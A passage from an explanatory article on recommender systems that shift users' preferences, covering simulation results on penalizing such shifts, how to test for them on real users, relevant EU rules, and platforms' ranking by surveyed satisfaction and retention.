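The penalized myopic policy did better than the unpenalized one on every measure, including engagement. This is possible because a myopic policy isn't optimized for the total over all steps, so a penalty can raise that total by chance. Carroll and colleagues call the behavior of penalized myopic systems "somewhat arbitrary", and there is little reason to expect the same gain elsewhere. The standard errors are all below 0.1, but they reflect variation between simulated histories, not between training runs.

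The choice among these four policies doesn't depend much on the exact penalty weights. If both weights equal ν, the unpenalized long-horizon policy has the best penalized score when ν is below about 0.12, the penalized myopic policy when ν is between about 0.12 and 0.16, and the penalized long-horizon policy when ν is higher. The experiment used 1/3, well above both thresholds. Policies trained at other weights would behave differently, but Carroll and colleagues did not report any. A milder penalty might have kept more of the engagement.

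### Training and scoring with a learned user model

A real company can't look up its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained policies on their learned user model, and used the same model to estimate every policy's scores. All four policies below are long-horizon:

| Trained on | Penalty | True engagement | Estimated engagement | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
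| Simulated users | No | 7.49 | 5.58 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Simulated users | Yes | 5.28 | 5.42 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned model | No | 6.40 | 6.49 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned model | Yes | 5.48 | 5.78 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

For the policies trained on the learned model, the penalty lowered true engagement from 6.40 to 5.48, or 14%. This is smaller than the 30% drop mainly because the unpenalized policy was worse to begin with. It earned less engagement than the one trained on the simulated users and scored lower by both initial preferences and preferences under random slates.

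The estimated sums correctly ranked both penalized policies above both unpenalized ones. They also overestimated the unpenalized policies, by 2.58 and 3.81 points, which made the penalty look less useful than it was. The estimates reversed the order of the two penalized policies, although Carroll and colleagues write that the estimates preserve the policies' relative ordering. The policy trained on the simulated users actually scored higher, 16.05 to 15.52, but its estimated score was lower, 14.87 to 15.15.

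The estimates of engagement were worse. For the policies trained on the simulated users, they showed a fall of 3%, from 5.58 to 5.42, instead of 30%. Such estimates could easily mislead a company. Suppose its current recommender learned from live users without a penalty, and it trains a penalized replacement on a user model. In this simulation, the estimates would predict a rise in engagement from 5.58 to 5.78 after the switch, but engagement would actually fall 27%, from 7.49 to 5.48.

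This is probably because the logs contain few users whom a policy had pushed steadily in one direction, so the model underestimated how much such users engage afterwards.

### What the simulation can't show

Carroll and colleagues trained the penalized policies to maximize the sum of the three scores and judged them by the same sum. Its increase shows that training can find a policy with these scores, but not that users were better off. Showing that would require a criterion left out of training, such as whether users would have agreed beforehand to the change in their preferences. The simulated users can't provide that test because they have no opinions about their own preferences.

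The size of the loss also depends on the users, which Carroll and colleagues deliberately built to give long-horizon policies an incentive to shift preferences. With a weaker incentive, the unpenalized policy would gain less from changing people, so a penalty would cause a smaller loss. The 30% figure is therefore not a forecast for any platform.

Each policy could choose from only six kinds of slate. With a larger catalog, the penalty might reduce engagement less, because the system could find items that please people without shifting their preferences. Dean and Morgenstern showed how to construct policies that keep preferences nearly constant under their assumed dynamics, provided that the available content is rich enough. But a larger catalog also offers more ways to manipulate people, so a penalized system would give up more engagement by avoiding them.

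A penalty can reduce engagement, make recommendations fit people's current tastes less accurately, prevent changes that people would welcome, and require more computation and data. The 2022 results quantify only the loss of engagement.

### Engagement in other simulations

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* measures a similar trade-off in a simulation with 100 users, 30 steps and 200 repetitions. A user's opinion lies between 0 and 1 and moves toward whatever the system recommends. Engagement is the opinion multiplied by the recommended position. As the system mixes in more random content, polarization and engagement fall.

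Under these formulas, a keen user who sees only content at position 1 ends up with an opinion of 1 and an engagement of 1. If 20% of her recommendations are random, the average position she sees is 0.9, her opinion settles around 0.9, and her average engagement is about 0.81. The random recommendations therefore move her opinion by a tenth of the scale and reduce her engagement by about 19%.

Achieving this with random content loses a lot of engagement. The paper argues that a ranking with a minimum share for each viewpoint would do better, because the system could pick items that offer a new viewpoint and still suit the user in other ways. It also acknowledges that people sometimes engage with content because it offends them. The simulation leaves this out, so its tradeoff between engagement and polarization may not hold on a real feed.

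A harm penalty can also appear to have no effect on engagement because the test ignores preference change. In a model by Chee and colleagues, the recommender never shows harmful items, but users who reject its suggestions may find some elsewhere. If preferences are fixed, every extra click on a recommendation makes harm less likely. The policy that maximizes clicks is therefore also the best under a harm penalty of any size, so adding the penalty changes neither the policy nor the number of clicks. This no longer holds once people come to like what they choose. In tests on film data with simulated choices, policies that accounted for such changes did up to 77% better than the baselines at combining clicks with low harm.

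### Accuracy

Part of a recommender's accuracy can come from changing its users. In the earlier example of an even slate of sensational and dry news, a reader with β = 1 picks her favorite kind 73% of the time, while a reader with β = 4, the highest value in the 2022 simulation, picks it 98% of the time. A system that makes people choose this consistently will predict their clicks better without learning any more about them, and a penalty would remove that advantage.

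A penalty can also lead a system to make less use of the information it has. The penalized long-horizon policy served users' initial preferences better than their current ones (scores of 6.21 and 5.28), even though it had good information about both.

Recent work on two other goals suggests that a system can pursue them without making its recommendations much worse:

- *Long-term reward.* *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a recommender for its total reward over a session. It loses only a "quite modest" amount of recall@100, the share of relevant items that appear among its top 100. It also has the highest estimated long-term value of the methods compared, though these are estimates from logs.
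- *Unfamiliar content.* In *Exploration on Demand* (2025), language models judged lists of five recommendations on behalf of users. For users with 50 past items, they preferred lists with some exploration 73% of the time. For users with only 10 past items, they slightly preferred lists without it. The paper cautions against treating these judgments as proof of what people want.

Neither study penalized a shift in preferences. The first result is somewhat worrying, because the goal of maximizing reward over a whole session can give a system an incentive to influence users. If a system can adopt that goal with little loss of accuracy, a standard accuracy test is a poor way to detect influence. The result on unfamiliar content is more relevant to penalties, because varied slates are one way to limit narrowing. But a penalty may require much larger changes to the slates than adding some exploration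 does.

All such comparisons depend on when they are made, because a remedy that appears effective in one round with little loss of accuracy may become less effective later, and keeping its effect might reduce accuracy further. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated the feedback between recommendations and consumption on several real datasets. When users followed recommendations at a fixed rate, the variety of what each person consumed declined over time under every recommender. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (Wang, Huang and Sang, 2025) likewise found that most of the seven news recommenders it tested offered a narrower range of topics over repeated rounds.

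The trade-off also depends on the design of the system. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate shoppers over 15 rounds of recommendation and retraining. Some of their recommenders represent each product as a short sequence of codes. Codes based on patterns of use led to more narrowing than codes based on what the products are, and larger models kept more variety. A company may be able to reduce narrowing by changing such design choices before giving up any accuracy. However, the shoppers were simulated and chose office supplies and toys, so the results are fairly weak evidence about political news.

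### Welcome changes

A penalty can make a system slower to help someone who wants to develop a new interest. *PaperFlow* (2026) offers some evidence of this from a system that recommends research papers each day. The paper compares the full system with one that keeps a fixed profile of the reader, using controlled episodes in which the reader's interests change. The fixed profile did slightly better on some measures of relevance, but the full system found more papers on the new topic, showed fewer on the old one and adapted sooner.

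A fixed profile is more extreme than a penalty, but a heavy penalty for leaving initial preferences would have a similar effect. A standard test can hide this problem. The relevance scores in the example came from fairly stable labels, which favored the version that adapted less. A designer who used only such scores could conclude that a penalty improves accuracy, when it has made the system slower to follow people's new interests.

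The 2022 simulation can't measure this loss either, because its penalty doesn't distinguish changes that users partly choose from other changes. On a real platform, a company could ask users which interests they hope to develop, then compare how many succeed with and without the penalty.

### Computation and data

The baseline is the main source of extra computation in training. Simulating a user for ten steps takes ten simulated choices. If the system also replays her history from the beginning under the baseline policy at every step, and averages over 100 replays, it needs another 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 5,500 simulated choices. Carroll and colleagues could skip most of this work because their baseline was random, but a personalized baseline would need the replays.

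Simulating users more realistically takes much more computation. Yang and colleagues used about 5,000 simulated shoppers on one dataset and 20,000 on another, and each choice took one call to a language model. Over 15 rounds, that comes to about 375,000 calls for each recommender tested on both datasets. Reinforcement learning would need many such runs, so a company would probably train on a user model that needs less computation and use language models only for final checks.

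Methods that account for users influencing one another need still more information. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* describes a system that uses only click data but needs separate estimators for people's opinions, their clicking habits and their effects on each other. For 1,000 users, there are a million such effects to estimate, one for each ordered pair, including each user with herself. The system also has to vary its recommendations at random to estimate these effects. In work by Mariano and Frasca, the best policy may require everyone's opinion to make a recommendation to one person. Versions that use less information are more practical but perform worse.

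Collecting suitable data can itself reduce engagement. The near-random slates used for the 2022 user model were shown only to simulated users, but a real platform would have to show them to people. On Kuaishou, users watched an average of 33.6% of a video served normally and 13.3% of one inserted at random. If a platform with those averages replaced 5% of its videos with random ones, and people watched the rest as before, the overall average would fall to 32.6%, a relative loss of about 3% before any penalty is applied.

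## Testing the estimates on real users

Nobody can observe a real person's preferences, so a test on real users can only check the estimates indirectly, by testing what they predict. If the estimator is right, people on the new policy should come to differ from similar people on another feed by about the predicted amount.

### The procedure

1. Write down the prediction before the test, with an outcome, a size and a date. For example, interest in political news will be 0.10 standard deviations higher after eight weeks. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how much people's answers vary. A shift of 0.05 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.)
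2. Assign users at random to the new policy or to a comparison feed.
3. Measure preferences outside the feed, because the feed controls what people can click on. The company could use a survey, a fixed test slate that neither policy chose, or a real choice such as which free magazine subscription to take.
4. Ask again some weeks after exposure ends. If the difference has gone by then, it may only have been a mood.

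Step 4 matters because immediate reactions can mislead. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* asked Twitter users how they felt about their political opponents after reading each tweet. Users felt worse about their opponents after tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm than after tweets from a chronological feed. According to the paper, it is unclear whether such effects last.

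With 6,300 answers in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 0.035 SD. If the model predicted a shift of 0.10 SD and the test measures 0.04 SD, the interval runs from 0.005 to 0.075 SD. That range excludes both zero and the predicted value, so the policy does shift preferences, but by less than the model predicted.

A model could predict the average preference shift correctly by luck, so a company can also check whether the users with the largest predicted shifts actually shifted the most. Estimating the difference in effect between two halves of the sample takes about four times as many people as estimating the overall effect with the same precision.

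### Choosing the comparison feed

| Comparison | What the difference measures | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | What this launch would change | Misses any shift that both policies cause |
| Random items | The effect of choosing items at all | Many people would stop using the app |
| Newest posts first | The effect of ranking | Past recommendations influenced whom people follow |
| Reduced use, or none | The effect of the whole product | Also cuts people off from friends and groups |
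| Option without profiling | The effect of using personal data to rank | Its design varies between platforms |

The old policy suits a launch decision, but measuring the platform's total effect takes a second comparison group.

A chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline for measuring preference shifts. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds during the 2020 US election. They found that these users spent much less time on the platforms, and that the content they saw included more political and more untrustworthy material. Any difference in preferences would therefore combine the effects of ranking, content and time spent.

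### The option without profiling

European law makes it widely possible to compare recommendations with and without profiling. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. "Very large" means more than 45 million users in the EU, according to the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*, which lists TikTok, Facebook and Instagram among the platforms with such an option. Article 38 doesn't specify what should replace the profile, so one platform might show popular posts and another the newest.

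The option works better as a comparison if people stay on it. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which Facebook and Instagram put users back on the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice persist for Dutch users. Meta changed its apps in January 2026, and an appeal court upheld the order in March. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court on procedural grounds. As of July 2026, the Commission had not issued an official interpretation of what these controls must look like. An experimenter in another EU country should therefore check that the setting lasts between sessions.

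People who find and choose the non-profiled feed are also unusual, particularly if the platform discourages it. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, has filed a complaint accusing YouTube of using deceptive design to steer people toward the profiled feed. Comparing people who switch with those who don't would confuse the feed's effect with existing differences between the two groups.

An outside researcher could instead prompt a random half of a sample to switch feeds, then compare everyone prompted with everyone else. But if only 10% switch in response, the measured difference is a tenth of the feed's real effect, and the test needs 100 times as many people as it would if everyone prompted switched. Paying volunteers to stay on an assigned feed works much better.

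The EU's data protection board says in its guidelines (EDPB, 2025) that a platform should not keep collecting personal data to profile users while this option is active. The company therefore can't keep inferring these users' preferences from their clicks, which is another reason to use surveys that people have agreed to answer.

Researchers may also be able to compare the same ranking with and without autoplay if the Digital Fairness Act passes. The Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would mostly require an off switch for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). It is not yet law, and Parliament and Council have yet to take positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026, *The Digital Fairness Act*).

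### How many people a test needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of answers needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the shift in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a test of a harmless policy gives a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real shift of size d four times in five.

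| Shift to detect | Answers needed per group | Invitations per group, if half respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,600 | 3,100 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 12,600 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,200 | 78,500 |

Halving the shift quadruples the sample. These numbers are small for a platform with 45 million users but large for a university.

Surveying users before the test can reduce the sample size needed. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones means that the sample needed to detect a 0.05 SD shift falls from 6,300 to about 3,200.

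The choice of outcome also affects the sample size. Suppose a policy increases interest in gambling by 2 SD in 1% of users. The average rises by only 0.02 SD, which takes 39,200 answers per group to detect. If the company instead counts people above a threshold, and their share rises from 2% to 3%, it needs about 3,800 answers per group. It has to choose that threshold before seeing the results.

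### What two large experiments could detect

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited active US users, and the researchers paid them to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment tested the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

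| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No significant change | No significant change |
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |

These outcomes are political attitudes, and some are closer to beliefs than to preferences. Still, the experiment gives a realistic idea of what a test of this size can find.

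The 95% interval for the 0.12 SD shift runs from 0.04 to 0.21. An interval that wide means the test had 80% power only for shifts of about 0.12 SD or more. If the true shift were 0.05, the test would have detected it about one time in five, and would have overestimated it each time, because an estimate had to be at least about 0.085 to be significant.

The result for switching the algorithmic feed off is more precise because more people started on it. The estimate and P value imply an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, so switching off probably reversed no more than a quarter of the change that switching on produced. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between the groups could explain part of the asymmetry.

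They also found a likely mechanism. People the experiment moved to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

More than 20,000 people took part in the Meta experiment on each platform, and the chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization. But the experiment only took the algorithm away from people who had already used it, so it can't show how the algorithm affected them when they first joined. A company testing a new policy should randomize people before they first see it, because removing the policy later may not reveal its effects.

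The choice of outcome also mattered, since a test on X that measured only partisanship would have found no effect. Partisanship isn't completely fixed, however. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X, in which a browser extension moved hostile partisan posts up or down and affected how people felt about the other party. A company should name its main outcome in advance and pick one that could plausibly change within the test period.

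### How a test can mislead

Clicks are easy to collect but also easy to misread. In *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations*, Sato (2021) simulated tests on film data in which he knew what each user would do with and without each recommendation. Users interacted with 31% of one system's recommendations and 29% of another's, but the first system's lowered the chance of an interaction by 19 percentage points, while the second's raised it by 28. Comparing total activity on all items avoids this mistake but still measures behavior rather than preferences.

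Sato also shows that mixing two systems' suggestions in one list requires fewer users than an ordinary A/B test. This works for measuring immediate responses but not preference shifts, because every user sees suggestions from both systems and both may influence their later preferences.

Surveying people at the start of a study can change the answers they give later. Gauthier and colleagues avoided this by asking about policy priorities and current events only at the end, but that left them without earlier answers to adjust for. A company with enough users can test for the effect by giving the first survey to a random half of each group and comparing the two halves' later answers.

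Drop-out can look like a preference shift. In the X experiment, 22.7% of people who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. If the extra people who left all had the most extreme views on one side, their absence could move the average by about 0.055 SD, as much as the shift the company is looking for. Gauthier and colleagues calculated bounds for this problem and concluded that it didn't drive their results. A company looking for smaller shifts has less room for error, so it should also try to survey people who have quit the app.

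Some users resist a recommender's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user's opinion as a number between −1 and 1. After she clicks on an item, her new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her latest opinion and the item's position. When she skips an item, her opinion drifts back toward the original.

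Suppose the first two weights are 0.3 and 0.2, which leaves 0.5 for the recommendation. If she starts at −1 and always clicks on items at 1, she ends up at 0.25, on the other side of the issue. If she gradually clicks less until she stops, she returns to −1. If she clicks less only when she has drifted too far, her drift stays within the limit she tolerates.

A test on such users could find almost no shift under a policy that pushes them hard. A survey might detect the drift before they react but miss it afterward. Falling use among people whose stated preferences hold steady would suggest this reaction, though boredom would look the same. The company should therefore ask people whether they skip things on purpose. These models are theoretical, and nobody knows how many users behave this way.

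**Users influence one another.** *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* extends the model to a network, in which friends' opinions affect a person even when she clicks on nothing. Suppose the weights are the same as before, but friends' opinions replace the person's own latest opinion. A woman's original opinion is 0, and the new policy has moved her friends to 0.5. If she is on the new policy and clicks on an item at 1, she moves to 0.6. If she is in a comparison group that gets no recommendations, her friends still move her to 0.2. The test measures a difference of 0.4, although the policy caused the full 0.6.

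Assigning whole towns or groups of friends to one policy reduces this problem, but the test then needs more answers because people in the same group tend to answer alike. With 50 people per group and 2% of the variation lying between groups, detecting a difference of 0.05 SD takes about 12,400 answers on each side instead of 6,300. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* mentions a slower effect that assigning groups still misses. People write more of the kinds of post that ranking rewards, and everyone on the platform sees those posts.

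**The shift may be too slow to detect in a short test.** The X experiment lasted seven weeks, and the Meta study measured effects for up to three months. If a policy shifts people's preferences by 0.01 SD a month, a three-month test designed to detect 0.05 SD will usually miss it, though the shift would reach 0.12 SD within a year.

### After release

The best protection against slow shifts is a holdback group, a random 1% or 2% of users whom the company keeps on the old policy for a year or more. Every few months it can survey them alongside a sample of everyone else. It should compare:

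- the average shift, and the share of people beyond the thresholds it set in advance
- answers to the meta-preference questions it asked before launch
- how often people press "show less", skip items on purpose or turn off profiling
- how concentrated each person's slates have become, especially on subjects such as sadness or body image.

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), in the text from the Council of the EU, requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks every year and before they deploy features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The listed risks include harm to mental well-being and civic discourse, but not preference change as such. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks, for example by testing and adapting their recommender systems.

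On 6 November 2026 the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, which concerns "rabbit holes" of increasingly similar videos. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission faulted both TikTok's risk assessment and its countermeasures, and that the finding matters for other very large platforms with similar feeds. The finding is preliminary, so TikTok can still contest it.

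A company should decide what would stop a rollout before it sees any results. Suppose its influence budget allows a shift of 0.10 SD. "No significant difference" is a bad standard for going ahead, because a small enough test will nearly always meet it. These rules are safer:

- Expand only if the whole 95% interval lies within the budget. With 6,300 answers per group, that requires an estimate below about 0.065.
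- If the estimate is within the budget but the interval extends beyond it, keep the rollout at its present size and collect more answers.
- Stop if the estimate exceeds the budget, or if the share of people beyond a harm threshold clearly rises.
- Stop if the shift is clearly larger than the model predicted, even if it is within the budget. The forecast for the following months comes from the same model.
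- Stop if many of the people who changed had said before launch that they didn't want to change in that way.

Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. Five checks at the 5% level raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Statisticians have stricter thresholds for repeated checks, but a company may reasonably accept some extra false alarms, since pausing a harmless policy for a month usually does less harm than leaving a harmful one running.

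## Ranking by surveyed satisfaction and long-term value

Published work from large platforms mostly addresses the problem that clicks and watch time are poor evidence of what people value, rather than preference shift. The platforms have responded by also optimizing for survey answers and signs that people will come back. This may prevent some unwanted shifts, but it doesn't explicitly penalize any of them.

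### From a survey to a ranking score

A survey changes a feed in four steps:

1. The platform asks a small random sample of viewers about a video or post they have just seen.
2. It trains a model to predict those answers from what it knows about the viewer, the item and the viewer's behavior.
3. It predicts an answer for every candidate item and adds the prediction to the ranking score.
4. It tests the new ranking on part of its traffic and keeps it if retention improves, meaning that people come back more.

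Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reviewed this practice in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms and several universities. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items. Random sampling gives these surveys an advantage over likes and comments, most of which come from a small share of users.

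Suppose a clickbait video has a click chance of 0.12 and satisfies 20% of those who click, while a documentary has a click chance of 0.06 and satisfies 90%. Ranking by click chance puts the clickbait first, but ranking by the chance of a satisfying click puts the documentary first, because 0.06 × 0.9 is 0.054 and 0.12 × 0.2 is 0.024.

Platforms usually blend satisfaction with other signals, so the ranking depends on the weight w given to satisfaction. If the score is the chance of a click times (1 − w + w × satisfaction), the documentary ranks above the clickbait only when w is above two thirds.

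Weak predictions can have the same effect. One platform told the workshop that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones. If half of all answers are positive, well-calibrated predictions with that correlation lie mostly between 40% and 60%. Suppose the model predicts 40% for the clickbait and 60% for the documentary. The clickbait then scores 0.048 and the documentary 0.036, so the clickbait again ranks higher, even though the platform ranks entirely by predicted satisfied clicks.

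The wording of the question also affects what the model learns. Workshop participants said that people rarely give a rating below 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low standard. YouTube once offered options up to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. People also answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world.

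### What platforms ask, and what happened to use

YouTube said in 2021 that when it added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, but it kept the change because it thought viewers were getting more value. It later began asking people to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts ratings for everyone else, and the company checks the predictions against survey responses it left out of training.

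YouTube now names long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the system's two goals, along with helping people find videos they want to watch. In 2025, Search Engine Journal quoted YouTube's Beaupré as saying that these measures are meant to capture how viewers "feel about the time they're spending". YouTube does not state on its own pages how heavily it weights the survey answers or how they affect use.

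Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules marked as matching a viewer's interests, only 48.3% did. A model based on the survey responses raised this precision to 63.2%. Facebook Reels now ranks videos modestly higher when the model predicts a strong match and lower when it predicts a weak one.

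In *Retentive Relevance*, a second Meta team (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. A model then predicts the answer for each viewer and video. If the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost. If it is below 0.38, the video gets a demotion that grows as the chance falls. Between those thresholds, the video's score stays the same.

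The video app Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the people who see the question click on it, so the app gets less than one answer per 10,000 views (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). To keep the behavioral data from outweighing these answers, the team used a separate part of the network to learn from them. That part then adjusts the main ranking model to favor videos that people said satisfied them.

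| Survey | Test | Reported changes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, match with interests | More than 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84%, total engagement +5.2% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues, intention to return | 14 days | Sessions per user +0.03%, "not interested" feedback −2.6% |
| Li and colleagues, satisfaction | 7 days, two settings | Retention +0.04% in both, watch time +0.56% and +0.46%, satisfied answers +0.9% and +0.5% |

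In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by item surveys helps retention, although several platforms had reported it privately. These tests now provide some, but the gains are tiny. An increase of 0.03% (95% interval 0.004% to 0.056%) is one extra session in about 3,300. The companies were also reporting on systems they had decided to launch, so failed attempts are probably missing from the record.

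Bakhshi and colleagues also compared how well three survey questions predicted whether someone would come back the next day. Without any survey answer, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer to the question about returning raised this to 83%. Adding answers about whether a video was worth the viewer's time, or matched her interests, made no significant difference.

A survey question that predicts retention is useful to a company that wants people to return, but predicting retention is a poor reason to prefer the question. Someone who can't put the app down may truthfully answer that she is very likely to return. If companies choose survey questions by how well they predict retention, they will tend to drop the ones that ask whether the time was well spent. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any longer-term value to users.

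Kuaishou has also used survey answers to check a ranking model that wasn't trained on them. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses signals that often conflict, as when a video ranks high on predicted watch time and low on predicted likes. Ordinary training gives every pair of videos the same weight, so the easy cases dominate. The paper's method gives more weight to pairs with conflicting signals, and its rankings agreed better with the survey answers.

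### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, tests how a feed would look if it were ranked by people's stated preferences. In February 2023 the team recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the team fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet they said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

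| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 SD |

The team then built a third feed from the same tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want more, and the feed showed the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

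As a side effect, the stated-preference feed showed readers fewer tweets by their political opponents, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in partisanship. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the engagement feed. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

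A feed like this would probably stir people up less, but it could entrench the views they already hold, much as reward lock-in does. The participants already used Twitter at least a few times a week, so past rankings had probably influenced what they said they wanted.

Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores. When the team broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the ranking greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. However, the experiment had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome, but it might also find enough agreeable posts to exclude the other side entirely.

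### Retention and the signals that predict it

Measuring retention can reveal some of the damage that a short test misses. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, such as the ones that demote clickbait. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. *Evaluating for the long term*, a 2026 industry paper, cites Meta analysts' account of how Facebook increased both satisfaction and use by sending only a few notifications.

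So a company that waits long enough can detect content that people tire of. But the music fan from the earlier example would still count as a success when measured by retention, whether or not she had wanted to become a fan.

Waiting two years is also impractical, so companies look for early behavior that predicts whether users will keep coming back. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) trained Pinterest's ranking model to predict whether someone would save an image and look at it again, usually within a week. In a two-month test with 24 million users, this increased the number of active users by 0.1%. Going back to a saved image takes more intention than clicking or lingering on one, so it is a better sign of value. Jiang and colleagues caution that people who are already more active may return to their saved images sooner.

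Wang and colleagues, also at Pinterest, tried to deal with this confusion by keeping only substitute rewards that still predicted later visits after they controlled for related signals. Several shallow signals failed this test. For example, people who clicked on more images returned more often, but the relationship turned negative after the team adjusted for how many images each person had seen.

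Statisticians call such an early signal a surrogate. A company can use past data to estimate how surrogates relate to retention, then use the first two weeks of a test to predict the result a year later. The prediction is reliable only if the new policy affects retention entirely through the surrogates and the past relationship still holds. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) relaxes the first condition by treating early outcomes as imperfect indicators of the delayed reward. None of these methods would predict the effect of a preference shift that is too slow to appear in the first two weeks.

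### Controls, broad surveys and approval across camps

Buttons such as "not interested" let people correct a feed directly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) observes that signals requiring more effort tend to be more deliberate. But at most of the workshop's platforms, no more than a few percent of people used any ranking control. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 US adults who use YouTube and found that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed.

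Default settings affect what people use more than optional controls do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on a setting that hides like counts. Only 0.72% of people turned it on themselves, but when Meta turned it on for them, 35% left it on. An analyst who sees that few people have changed a setting therefore can't conclude that they are content with it.

Users rarely press negative feedback buttons, but the presses are still informative. Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used it in ranking. "Worth your time" answers rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

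Surveys about the whole service, or about life in general, come closer to measuring what matters, but their results barely change when the ranking does. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to assess a major ranking change, using a comparison group that had gone without the change for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues put typical effects on such broad outcomes below 0.05 SD after one to six months. They add that effects may be much larger for a small number of vulnerable people, such as those with eating disorders who see a lot of diet videos.

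Another approach, bridging-based ranking, favors posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. X's Community Notes, which began at Twitter as Birdwatch, selects fact-checking notes this way. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of higher quality, with less bullying. Bridging-based ranking could limit a feed's tendency to push people further into their own camp, but it doesn't protect against a shift that both camps share. For example, if people on both the left and the right come to love betting videos, those videos will score highly.

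### Can satisfaction reward a shift?

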